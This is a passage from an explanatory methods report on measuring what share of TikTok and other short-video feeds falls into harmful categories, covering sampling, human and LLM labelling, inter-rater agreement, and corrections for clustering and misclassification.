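Science Feedback could settle much of this by recalculating the October share using only the videos that its search software found. If the share had still risen, the new interface couldn't be the cause. Until then, the evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that the share rose on the five topics. Even a confirmed rise wouldn't show that the recommender had changed, because people may have posted more false videos.

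Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* concludes that the measures are ready to serve as formal benchmarks in audits, mainly because results were consistent between waves. Consistency is good evidence against random noise, but a keyword list that overstates misinformation will do so in both waves. The method suits tracking one platform over time, provided the collection method stays fixed, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that a quarter of what TikTok shows is false.

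### Sampling without keywords

Researchers can sample videos without keywords by guessing the videos' addresses. Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, worked out how TikTok numbers its posts. The first 32 bits of each 64-bit identifier give the second when the user created the post, and the next ten give the millisecond. The other 22 could take over four million values, but the researchers found only a few hundred patterns among 225,000 known posts, some of which seem to depend on the data centre. That left 504 possible identifiers per millisecond, or about 1.8 billion for an hour. The team requested each one from TikTok's website and kept those that led to a post.

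They checked for missing patterns with the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of patterns found only once to estimate how much remains undiscovered. Their estimated coverage was above 99%. They collected every available post from one hour on 10 April 2024, and from one minute of each hour across a day, and estimated that users had created 269 million posts that day.

Users had created about 12 million posts in the hour, but only 5.2 million were still available. Across both collections, about 23% of posts had been deleted and another 23% were private, while TikTok was still reviewing 7%. Collecting the data took five months, and older posts are more likely to be unavailable. Any audit of harmful content that starts late will therefore miss some of that content, as happens with donated histories.

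Even a complete list of uploads doesn't show what people saw. In the hour's data, a cluster of 2,995 posts about soldiers and the military made up 0.06% of posts but about 0.12% of views, because its posts averaged 5,200 views against 2,500 for all posts. A cluster of 410 posts about Palestinian protest made up 0.008% of posts but only about 0.001% of views. To measure exposure, an auditor has to weight these posts by views or draw a view-weighted sample from them, as SIMODS did with its keyword collection.

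The resulting figure would cover everything posted in that hour, whatever its subject, and would supply the $q$ that SIMODS lacks. However, the sample would contain few relevant videos. If the five topics took up 5% of views, a view-weighted draw of 500 would contain about 25 videos on them, of which perhaps six would be false. SIMODS needed only a few thousand labels because keywords concentrate the fact-checkers' effort on the videos in dispute. An auditor with enough money could use both methods, estimating $q$ from identifiers and the misinformation share from a larger sample on the five topics.

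Researchers could also use identifier sampling to check the data that platforms provide. Steel and colleagues found that view and like counts in their data followed a different pattern from those in an earlier study that used TikTok's research interface. SIMODS took some of its October videos from that interface, and any error in the view counts would carry over into the sampling weights.

### Looking for a change after the US takeover

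Public view counts can also help test claims that a platform has suddenly changed its feed. On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced that a group of mostly American investors would take majority ownership of its US business. Users soon complained that TikTok was suppressing videos criticising President Trump or the immigration agency ICE, or mentioning the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some said political videos had largely disappeared from their For You feeds.

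Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), by eight academics, tracked public posts whose descriptions or metadata contained certain words. The political words included "ice", "trump", "epstein" and the names of Alex Pretti and Renee Good, whom federal agents had shot in Minneapolis. The non-political words, used for comparison, were "recipe" and "oscar". The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

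Posts on every subject fell almost to zero on 25 January, three days after the announcement, and posts about the shootings and ICE recovered within about 24 hours. Total views followed the same pattern. TikTok blamed a server outage, and a winter storm had cut power in the region where its cloud provider, Oracle, has data centres. Political censorship wouldn't explain why recipe posts fell too, so the comparison is strong evidence against a sudden, broad suppression of the political subjects tested.

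It is much weaker evidence against anything subtler. The academics note that TikTok could have hidden a small number of posts without visibly changing the totals. It could also have suppressed only one side. Suppose critics of ICE get half the views of videos mentioning it. If TikTok cut those views by 20% and raised the views of ICE's supporters by the same amount, the total wouldn't change. Detecting that would require labelling each video's stance as well as counting keywords. The analysis also couldn't cover private posts, other keywords, or the reported blocking of the word "Epstein" in private messages.

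The analysis also couldn't test the complaint about For You feeds directly, because total views don't show who received a video or how it reached them. TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm. Benjamin Guinaudeau, who led the analysis and also worked on the French protest study, told NPR that researchers could see a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content. But he said subtle changes to the recommender are "nearly impossible to detect" without more data from TikTok.

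## Sorting videos into categories

Calculating what share of the videos people saw belongs to a category requires first deciding which videos belong in it. A person or a model labels each video. Researchers usually start with written definitions, have at least two people label the same small sample, and measure how much they agree. They then test a model against those labels before using it on the remaining videos.

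### Writing the definitions

A category such as "sad" needs written rules, called a codebook, that define what it includes. A breakup song, a joke about loneliness and a therapist's explanation of depression could each be counted as sad or not. The codebook has to cover such cases in advance, because two careful people may otherwise label them differently.

Auditors need to decide whether to categorize videos by subject or by tone. *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) used a codebook for German-language TikTok news in which coders judge whether news is negative by its topic and ignore its tone, so a cheerful report on flood damage is negative news. A regulator worried about the mood of a feed might want coders to judge by tone instead.

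In their study of drift, Pecher and colleagues defined vaccine stances carefully but political ones carelessly. Their pro-vaccine label covers videos that urge people to get vaccinated, and also videos that acknowledge side effects in specific cases or say that vaccinated people can still catch Covid. Without that rule, the model might have labeled a doctor's honest account of side effects as anti-vaccine. For politics, the prompt assigns "anything related to Trump" to the right-leaning side, which, read literally, includes videos attacking him. The model chose the correct side for 94% of the political test videos, so it can't usually have followed the literal wording, but another model might. If it did mislabel any attacks on Trump, those errors would have made the left lean that the team found in its two-sided accounts look smaller than it was.

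### Measuring agreement between people

Yan and Wu followed the usual procedure in their audit of TikTok comments. They read a random set of comments together and wrote a codebook with five labels: for or against Democrats, for or against Republicans, and neutral. Each then labelled the same 100 comments alone. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

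Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the proportion of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 100 videos:

| | Ben: sad | Ben: not sad |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: sad** | 10 | 4 |
| **Anna: not sad** | 6 | 80 |

They agree on 90 videos, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Anna calls 14% of the videos sad and Ben 16%. If they had applied the label at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.14 × 0.16 + 0.86 × 0.84 = 74.5% of videos. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

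Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories, which are often the ones regulators care about. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers label 1,000 posts on X about the 2024 US election. The workers agreed on whether a post was satire 92% of the time, but the average kappa was only 0.16. Two people would get the same figures if each labeled five of 100 posts as satire and only one post was on both lists. *A Multimodal Framework for Measuring Creator Communication on Short-Form Video* (2026) also reports 92% agreement, between a model and an expert on whether a TikTok video belonged to a theme about October 7, but with a kappa of 0.75. An auditor who reported only the 92% would make the satire labels look as reliable as the October 7 ones.

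Low agreement can come from careless labellers. In the X study, workers at first ticked "true" or "false" for everything, until the researchers hired only people with good records. But careful experts can disagree too. The October 7 example comes from a study of 16 creators active in Jewish advocacy, in which two experts with doctoral training in psychology also judged the creators' persuasive strategies, with an average kappa of 0.42. Similarly, Paekivi and Karjus (2026), in *Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation*, labelled about 10,000 Estonian videos on 77 features and found that people and models could fairly reliably label what was plainly visible or said, but struggled with deeper meanings. An auditor should therefore prefer a category like "the speaker describes self-harm" to one like "the video normalises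 despair", even though the second is closer to the auditor's concern.

Labellers' politics can also affect their labels. In the X study, conservative workers applied "hate speech" more often and "speculation" less often than others. Only 34 workers took part, three of them Republicans, and each labelled about 88 posts, so one or two strict individuals could account for much of the Republican pattern. Even so, auditors of political content have good reason to recruit labellers from across the spectrum and publish how each group labelled.

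### Combining several people's labels

Researchers also need a rule for combining several people's answers into one label. In *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,492 short videos that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube recommended to profiles posing as 8- and 16-year-olds. They used existing ratings by 32 people, who had marked whether videos were "problematic" (unsuitable for under-13s because of things like nudity or violence) or "mentally distressing" (likely to cause anxiety or depression). A distressing video might imply that something is wrong with the viewer or invite comparison with other people's lives.

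Xue and colleagues put a video in a category if at least one rater marked it as belonging there. Under this rule, 833 (50%) of the 1,676 videos with usable English captions counted as distressing and 651 (39%) as problematic. But across the whole collection, on average only about one rater in six marked a given video as either. The distressing category includes videos with captions about hatching pythons and making a $2,000 pizza for a celebrity.

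Counting a video as harmful if any one rater marks it makes sense for a first search, when missing a harmful video is worse than checking a harmless one. It is a poor way to estimate the share of harmful videos because the result rises with the number of raters. If each rater wrongly marks 5% of harmless videos, and their mistakes are independent, five raters will together flag 23% of them. Requiring three of the five to agree lowers this to about 0.1%. The claim that half of the videos recommended to children are distressing would therefore need a stricter rule than a single mark.

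### What a model needs from a video

Labeling 80,000 videos by hand costs too much, so researchers use a model for most of them. Cheaper methods give the model only the caption and hashtags, which many ordinary users leave blank or fill with tags such as "fyp". Better methods add a transcript of the speech, the text on the screen, still frames or the whole video with its sound.

Pipal and colleagues tested how much each of these inputs matters. They gave six freely downloadable models the same videos in up to nine forms and compared the labels with people's. They used 603 TikTok news videos, 400 videos from the site BitChute, half of them hateful, and 650 clips from English-language sitcoms. They scored the labels with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the F1 scores for each possible label. F1 combines the share of a category's videos that the model finds with the share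 of the videos it puts in that category that belong there.

| Question | What can reveal the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the news story about? | Speech, on-screen text, images | 0.52 to 0.80 from text, 0.70 to 0.77 from video, depending on the model |
| Is a journalist visible, and what kind of footage is it? | Images | Frames with sound beat text by 0.36 on average |
| Does the video use music? | Sound | Two of the six models almost never detected it |
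| Is it hateful? | Any of them | Removing the sound from frames cost 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Is the speaker sarcastic? | Words, context, tone, facial expression | The best input differed sharply between models |

A model may not use all the information it receives. Both models that failed to detect music could transcribe English speech well. When the researchers asked them directly whether there was music in the first 30 seconds of 150 news videos, the answer was yes for 2% or fewer, though human coders had heard music in 72% of the full videos. An auditor looking for videos that set ordinary footage to sad songs could get an estimate near zero because the model isn't detecting the songs.

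Giving a model both text and video rarely helped in these tests. It beat the better single input by 0.02 or more in only 14% of comparisons. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, Zhu and Gligorić (2026) found that combining them did help with TikTok topics. Their model matched each of 900 videos to one of 18 hashtags and was right 71% of the time from transcripts alone, 71% from frames alone, and 82% to 83% from both. This is probably because professional news repeats the same facts in speech, captions and pictures, while an ordinary dance or make-up video doesn't. Frames can also contain on-screen text, which a transcript leaves out but which Pipal and colleagues had included in their text version. An auditor should test the options on a sample of the videos being audited, and cost needn't determine the choice. Zhu and Gligorić packed 16 frames into one image for about $0.007 per video, against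 $0.34 for one frame per second, or roughly $700 instead of $34,000 for 100,000 videos.

### Testing a model against people

Yan and Wu tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 100 comments they had labelled themselves. It matched their labels on 84%, with a kappa of 0.79, about the same level of agreement as the two researchers had with each other. They gave the model each video's description along with the comment because a comment such as "he's finished" makes no sense without it.

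The test by Pecher and colleagues matters more for this subject because it concerned videos and because the model's labels decided what their accounts watched. They searched TikTok for phrases such as "proof earth is flat" and labelled 350 of the results by hand: 50 on each of the four contested topics, split evenly between the two sides, 50 on cooking, and 100 on none of these. They then compared nine models and several prompts, and GPT-4.1 did best:

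| Topic | Topic correct | Stance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat earth | 98% | 100% |
| Vaccines | 95% | 90% |
| Climate change | 98% | 98% |
| US politics | 96.5% | 94% |

Adding a transcript of the audio raised accuracy by an average of 2% for classifying topic and 6% for classifying stance, probably because a caption often names the subject, while speakers express their opinions aloud.

These scores probably somewhat overstate how well the models would label stance in a real feed. Each stance score comes from 50 videos, so the 90% for vaccines is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The team also chose the winning model and prompt on the same videos that it used to report the scores, which favours whichever combination happened to suit those videos. Most importantly, a search for "proof earth is flat" finds videos that argue openly for a flat earth, while a feed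 also delivers hints, jokes and half-serious remarks. Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that their searches may have missed less straightforward videos, and they report that the stance errors came from videos with mixed positions, on which the human labellers also agreed less.

The topic scores may understate the model's accuracy on a real feed. The figure of 96.5% implies that each topic test used 200 videos: 50 on the topic, 50 on cooking and 100 others. For vaccines, 95% would then mean ten errors. The researchers say that all the topic errors were false positives, so the model would have wrongly labelled 10 of the 150 other videos, or 7%, as vaccine videos. At that rate, it would have wrongly labelled more than 600 of the roughly 10,000 videos that the vaccine accounts received. It found only about 120 vaccine videos in total, so its real error rate on unrelated videos must have been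 far lower. Perhaps the unrelated videos in the test were unusually close to the topics.

A single accuracy figure does not show this difference, so auditors should report sensitivity, the proportion of videos in the category that the labeller classifies correctly, and specificity, the same proportion for videos outside it. They should measure both on videos drawn from the feeds under study. If a category is rare, a random sample will contain too few examples, so people should label an extra sample of the videos that the model put in the category. They should also check many of the videos it rejected, to find those it missed.

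The drift study's main result holds despite these doubts. Even if the model had missed half of the climate videos, the accounts seeded with climate content would have received only 12 such videos in 15 days.

### When a different model gives a different share

A labeller with high accuracy can still give a poor estimate of the share of videos in a category. Suppose 100 of 1,000 videos are sad. A labeller that misses 30 of them and wrongly labels 30 others as sad is 94% accurate, and its estimate of 10% is exactly right because the errors cancel. A labeller that finds all 100 but wrongly labels 50 others as sad is 95% accurate but estimates 15%.

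For each model and yes-or-no category, Pipal and colleagues chose the input with the highest score and compared the resulting share of videos with the share from human labels. In 45% of cases the two differed by more than ten percentage points. The samples contained unusually many hateful and sarcastic videos, so the errors might be smaller in an ordinary feed. But if a harmful category's true share on a platform is 3%, an error of even three points could double the reported share.

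The choice of model alone can produce differences of this size. Wang and colleagues gave six models the same prompt and nearly 100,000 election posts. The share they labelled as speculation ranged from 32.8% to 58.6%. The prompt defined speculation partly as unverified claims that people spread for political advantage, which leaves a lot to judgement. The models agreed more on conspiracy theories, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.75, but the shares still ranged from 16.7% to 26.9%, which would be a wide range in a legal case.

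In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, who are not the team behind the gaming and food audit, measured how often such choices change a study's conclusion. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real difference than by showing a false one. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance and fell as the real differences grew.

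A researcher who wanted a particular answer could often get it by choosing the model and prompt wording. When a hypothesis had no true effect, at least one combination of the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt produced a statistically significant effect in 94.4% of cases. When a real difference existed, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases. In an audit, a campaign group could keep the prompt that finds the most sad videos, and a platform could keep the one that finds the fewest.

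The models in this 2025 study are now well behind the strongest ones, and Pipal and colleagues used models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they can't remove the ambiguity of a category like speculation, and a regulator would still need to show how much its result depended on its choice.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues recommend fixing the model, prompt and video inputs in writing before seeing any results, which prevents the worst abuse. This doesn't show that the choices were good, so an auditor should also run reasonable alternatives and publish all the resulting shares. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out a protocol for this that uses several models, several prompt wordings and repeated runs. Repeating an identical run reveals the least, since the models Pipal and colleagues tested reproduced 97%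 to 99.8% of their own labels.

Human labels remain the best safeguard. In the hypothesis tests, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. The auditor should also save every label and, ideally, use a model that others can download, because companies withdraw older models. Google retired one while Wang and colleagues were still deciding which models to use.

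### Videos that don't fit

Irony is hard for both people and models to recognise. Two rounds of human labelling for the sitcom clips reached kappas of only 0.23 and 0.59, and groups of three models found only about half of the posts that crowd workers called satire. Pecher and colleagues' definitions count a video that makes fun of flat-earthers as opposing the theory, but the model still has to recognise the joke. Their search phrases included parodies of anti-vaccine advertisements for one side and parodies of vaccine advertisements for the other, and a transcript of either might read like one from a genuine advertisement. Auditors of misinformation could label possible satire separately, have people review those videos, and report the share of misinformation both with and without them.

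Many videos also belong to more than one category. Zhu and Gligorić made their model choose a single hashtag for each video, and it assigned "funnyvideos" to 10.7% of videos when creators had used it for 5.0%. A funny video of a dog could reasonably go under either "dogs" or "funnyvideos". Creators also choose hashtags to reach more people, so both the model's errors and the creators' may contribute to the gap. It's usually better to ask about each category separately and let a video belong to several, though the shares may then add up to more than 100%.

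Smaller languages add errors at the first step, transcription. Even in German, which is widely spoken, the six models that Pipal and colleagues tested got 37% to 77% of the words in a typical clip wrong, compared with 5% to 11% in English. The researchers had only an automatic transcript to check the German against, so errors in that transcript may explain part of the gap. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on Bangla hate speech and found that the labels changed with the wording of the prompt. An EU-wide audit therefore needs native speakers to test its model in every language it covers. If the model misses more harmful videos in Slovak than in French, for example, Slovak feeds will look safer than they are.

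New trends are also easy to miss. Users invent hashtags such as "SkinnyTok", which names a trend promoting extreme thinness, faster than researchers update codebooks, and a model may have finished training before a term existed. Human reviewers should check a random sample of the feed every month to catch these trends. When they add one to a category's definition, they also have to relabel older videos, or the category's share of the feed will appear to jump on the day the definition changed.

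Deleted videos can't be labelled unless someone saved them. Xue and colleagues downloaded their videos about five months after the experiment collected the links. By then, 1% of the TikTok videos and 11% of the Instagram ones were unavailable. Unavailable videos should have their own label, because counting them as harmless would reward a platform for deleting harmful videos after people had seen them.

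### Harmless alone, harmful in quantity

The EU's case against TikTok depends on videos that ordinary labelling handles badly. According to Martin, officials deliberately examined videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips, which they consider damaging when young or vulnerable people see them repeatedly. Psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design helped analyse about 20,000 videos. A labeller asked whether each of these videos was harmful would usually be right to say no, so the harmful share would be close to zero even in a feed made up entirely of them.

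The labeller should instead record each video's theme, such as dieting or loneliness, and leave harm to be judged later from how many such videos a person saw and how close together. But themes as broad as the European Commission's, such as sadness, also include helpful videos. Xue and colleagues use "unintended" for the harm that well-meant mental health videos can cause, such as when a clip meant to raise awareness of anxiety upsets a viewer who already has it. TikTok could fairly object if an auditor counted a recovering patient's advice together with a video that praises starvation.

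A second label could usefully record whether each video encourages the behaviour, merely depicts it, or offers help. The auditor could then report a run of 40 videos about eating disorders and how many came from people in recovery. Clinicians could also judge whole sequences instead of single videos, with two clinicians judging the same sequences to measure how often they agree. TikTok is likely to ask for that rate of agreement if the Commission relies on expert judgement.

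### Who should set the categories

Platforms already have categories for deciding what to remove. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform safety system that uses model labels, checked against a reference set, to estimate daily how much content breaks each policy. Such a system would give an auditor consistent figures over time. But the DSA covers risks to elections, minors and mental well-being, and a permitted video can contribute to any of them. In TikTok's reported review of the 16-year-old's feed, far more videos had themes such as sadness than broke the rules, so a report that used only the platform's rules would have missed most of what worried the senators.

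Platforms also control their own definitions. A company that narrows its bullying policy can report less bullying without changing what it recommends. Researchers and campaign groups don't have that conflict of interest, but striking results bring them attention, which gives them a reason to define harm broadly. Regulators have the legal authority to say which risks matter, but an official who decides what counts as too sad or too political is judging lawful speech. The Commission says its case isn't about removing content, but a platform that fears a fine may still show fewer videos in any category a regulator counts, including those by people seeking or offering help.

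The most defensible arrangement is for the regulator to derive the categories from the risks in the law, with help from clinicians, election specialists and young users, and to publish the definitions before the audit starts. TikTok and outside researchers could then label the same sample of videos and see where their labels differ. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That is a good reason to hide how its test accounts behave, but a weaker reason to withhold definitions. A platform that knew exactly what counts as a video about extreme dieting could use the definition to keep borderline videos from being counted, but it could also use it to find extreme dieting videos and space them out in feeds, which is what the regulator wants.

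## Calculating the share and its margin of error

Once every sampled video has a label, the auditor can calculate the share with one division. Estimating how far the result could be from the true share takes longer, because the auditor saw only part of what people watched and some of the labels are wrong.

### The estimate and its sampling error

Let $S$ be the true share of impressions in a category and $\hat S$ the auditor's estimate. For the $i$-th of $n$ sampled videos, $y_i$ is 1 if the labeller put it in the category and 0 if not. Its weight $\omega_i$ is the number of impressions it received divided by its chance of selection. The estimate is

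$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i y_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this estimator every day to measure views of rule-breaking posts. When videos are sampled in proportion to their views, all the weights are equal, so the estimate is the fraction of sampled videos in the category. If the auditor instead gives every video the same chance of selection, each sampled video counts in proportion to its views.

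The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For independent draws it is approximately

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \omega_i^2 (y_i - \hat S)^2}}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

With equal weights, the standard error simplifies to $\sqrt{\hat S(1-\hat S)/n}$. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval extends that far on either side of the estimate. If the auditor repeated the measurement many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For a share of 8% measured on 100,000 independent videos, the margin is 0.17 percentage points.

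Small samples do much worse. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the example of a platform where 2% of posts break the rules. A sample of ten posts will probably contain none or one, so the estimate will be 0% or 10%. To find the sample size for a chosen margin $h$, the auditor can turn the formula round:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,S(1-S)}{h^2}$$

Measuring an 8% share to within one percentage point takes about 2,830 independent videos. The margin of error has to be small relative to the category's share. Sekwenz and colleagues praise Snapchat's first risk assessment for stating its margin of error, ±5%. If that means percentage points, it would be adequate for a category that fills 40% of views but too wide for one that fills 2%.

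### Many videos from few users

The calculation above treats each video as a separate draw, but videos in one person's feed resemble each other. If the first 50 videos in a feed are mostly about football, the next 450 probably are too, and they add little information about other users. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this. It is 0 if one user's videos are no more alike than videos from different users, and 1 if every feed lies entirely inside or entirely outside the category. With $m$ videos from each user, the square of the standard error grows by a factor called the design effect:

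$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 200 users supply 500 videos each and $\rho$ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the 100,000 videos carry the information of 100,000 ÷ 50.9, or about 1,965 independent ones. For an 8% share the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{1965}} = 0.012$$

or 1.2 points, seven times the 0.17 that the auditor would get by ignoring the users.

For a category with an 8% share, even a correlation of 0.1 means that individual users' shares have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so some people see almost none of the category and others see a lot. The correlation would be higher for subjects that a minority watches heavily, which are the subjects that complaints about rabbit holes concern.

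Recruiting more users reduces the margin of error, but collecting longer histories hardly helps. Even an unlimited number of videos from each of the 200 users would be equivalent to at most 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 independent videos. To measure the 8% share to within one point, an auditor could label 500 videos from each of about 290 users or 100 videos from each of about 310. The second option requires 20 more users but over 110,000 fewer labels.

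Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the effect of ignoring this kind of dependence. They used 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts, in which human coders had marked every appearance of the prime minister. Since they knew the true share of frames (10.9%), they drew repeated samples and counted how often the 95% intervals contained it. Intervals that treated frames as independent contained it in only 25% to 54% of runs. Intervals that allowed for clustering within broadcasts contained it in 93% to 95% of runs in every setting but one, where few broadcasts had labels. Frames from the same broadcast had a correlation of 0.71, much higher than in the feed example, but a typical broadcast supplied only 18 frames, compared with 500 videos per user in the feed example. An interval for that feed with a margin of 0.17 points, instead of the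 correct 1.2, would contain the true share only about 22% of the time.

The same calculation applies to test accounts. An experiment with three accounts in each group has only three observations per group of how the recommender treats such an account, no matter how many videos they scroll through.

### Resampling whole users

Auditors can use the bootstrap for quantities that have no convenient error formula, such as the proportion of users above a threshold or the longest run of similar videos. The auditor draws 200 users at random from the original 200, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor keeps all the videos of each selected user, recalculates the figure, and repeats this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval.

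*Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) resampled 4,772 users in this way and kept all of each selected user's records. Resampling individual videos instead would break up the feeds and again make the interval far too narrow.

A bootstrap interval reflects only the sources of variation that are resampled. The conspiracy study's intervals for how users moved between groups of similar narratives account for variation among users but not for uncertainty about how the narratives were grouped. Science Feedback designed its SIMODS intervals to account for both sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers. Resampling can also show when a few items drive a result. Pinterest's system flags days on which a handful of heavily viewed posts dominate the estimate, and specialists then check those posts by hand.

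### Correcting for wrong labels

A larger sample doesn't fix labelling errors. Let $p$ be the share that the labeller reports, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The labeller reports the cases that it finds plus the other videos that it wrongly includes:

$$p = Se \cdot S + (1-Sp)(1-S)$$

Suppose 2% of videos are about self-harm, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 videos, 20 are about self-harm, and the labeller finds 18 of them. It also wrongly includes 49 of the other 980, so it reports 67 videos, or 6.7%, more than three times the true share.

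Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in $S$ gives

$$p = S(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for $S$ gives

$$\hat S = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical tests, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. In the example, the estimated share is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85, or 2%.

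The correction works only if the error rates are right. If the auditor assumes a specificity of 96%, the same 6.7% is corrected to 0.027 ÷ 0.86, or 3.1%. At 94% the result is 0.8%, and at 93% it is −0.4%, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters far less here, and assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the result only from 2% to 2.3%. This is because nearly every video lies outside a rare category, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views go to rule-breaking posts, a false alarm rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of the reported cases wrong.

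The auditor has to estimate the error rates from videos that people have checked, so they carry their own uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the full variance. If people checked $a$ videos inside the category and $b$ outside it, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat S) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \hat S^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{a} + (1-\hat S)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{b}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

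With $n$ = 1,965 independent videos from the clustering example, $a$ = 100 and $b$ = 500, the corrected estimate is 2%, plus or minus 2.6 points. Raising $b$ to 5,000 cuts the margin to 1.5 points, whereas collecting unlimited feeds with $b$ still at 500 would only cut it to 2.2. Most of the checking effort should therefore go to videos outside the category, which is how Pinterest sizes its own checks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing the checked videos between the two groups to reduce the margin.

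In medical surveys, correcting for test errors can shrink an estimated share and leave it highly uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV. A coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a similar problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the survey's revised estimates were 1.2% before demographic weighting and 2.8% after. One reanalysis gave 0.27% and 3.21%, and another gave a range of 0% to 2.1%.

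Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the estimator often gives negative shares. An auditor who gets one shouldn't just report zero, because a negative share can mean that the assumed error rates don't fit the feeds. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the usual interval, proposed by Rogan and Gladen, performs poorly because it assumes the errors follow a bell curve. Bootstrapping the checked videos and the main sample separately avoids that assumption.

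### Error rates from somewhere else

Reusing a labeller's error rates across languages saves the expense of checking more videos, but it can hide a problem. Suppose the true share is 2% in both French and Slovak feeds, and the labeller's specificity is 95% in French but 97% in Slovak. The labeller flags 6.7% of the French videos and 4.7% of the Slovak ones. Correcting both figures with the French error rates gives 2% for France and −0.3% for Slovakia, so Slovakia appears to have no problem.

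Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure when AI models graded other models' exam answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by $J = Se + Sp - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that is guessing. A small $J$ therefore magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. On biology questions, one grader had a $J$ of 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident finding that the better model was worse. An auditor comparing teenagers with adults, or one country with another, should measure $J$ in each group and publish it.

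The checked videos should also come from the same sampling procedure as the main estimate. If a labeller makes more mistakes on popular videos, error rates from a sample that counts every video equally will be wrong for impressions.

### A few human labels for many model labels

Another approach doesn't need sensitivity or specificity at all. In prediction-powered inference, a model labels every video and people label a random subset, and the average disagreement between them corrects the model's total. If $f_i$ is the model's label, $N$ the number of videos the model labelled and $n_h$ the number that people labelled, then

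$$\hat S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h}(y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the model labels 100,000 videos and puts 6.7% of them in the category. People label a random 2,000 of these videos and find 40 in the category, where the model had found 134. The model overcounted by 94 in 2,000, or 4.7 percentage points, and subtracting this from 6.7% gives an estimated share of 2%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method under this name and called the second term the rectifier. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. This is reassuring for an audit because the formula has a long record and the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is.

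A bad model can still make the estimate less precise than ignoring the model altogether. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the model's labels by a number $\lambda$, chosen from the data. A $\lambda$ of 1 gives the formula above, and a $\lambda$ of 0 uses the human labels alone. The following margins, in percentage points, assume 2,000 human labels and a model with 90% sensitivity:

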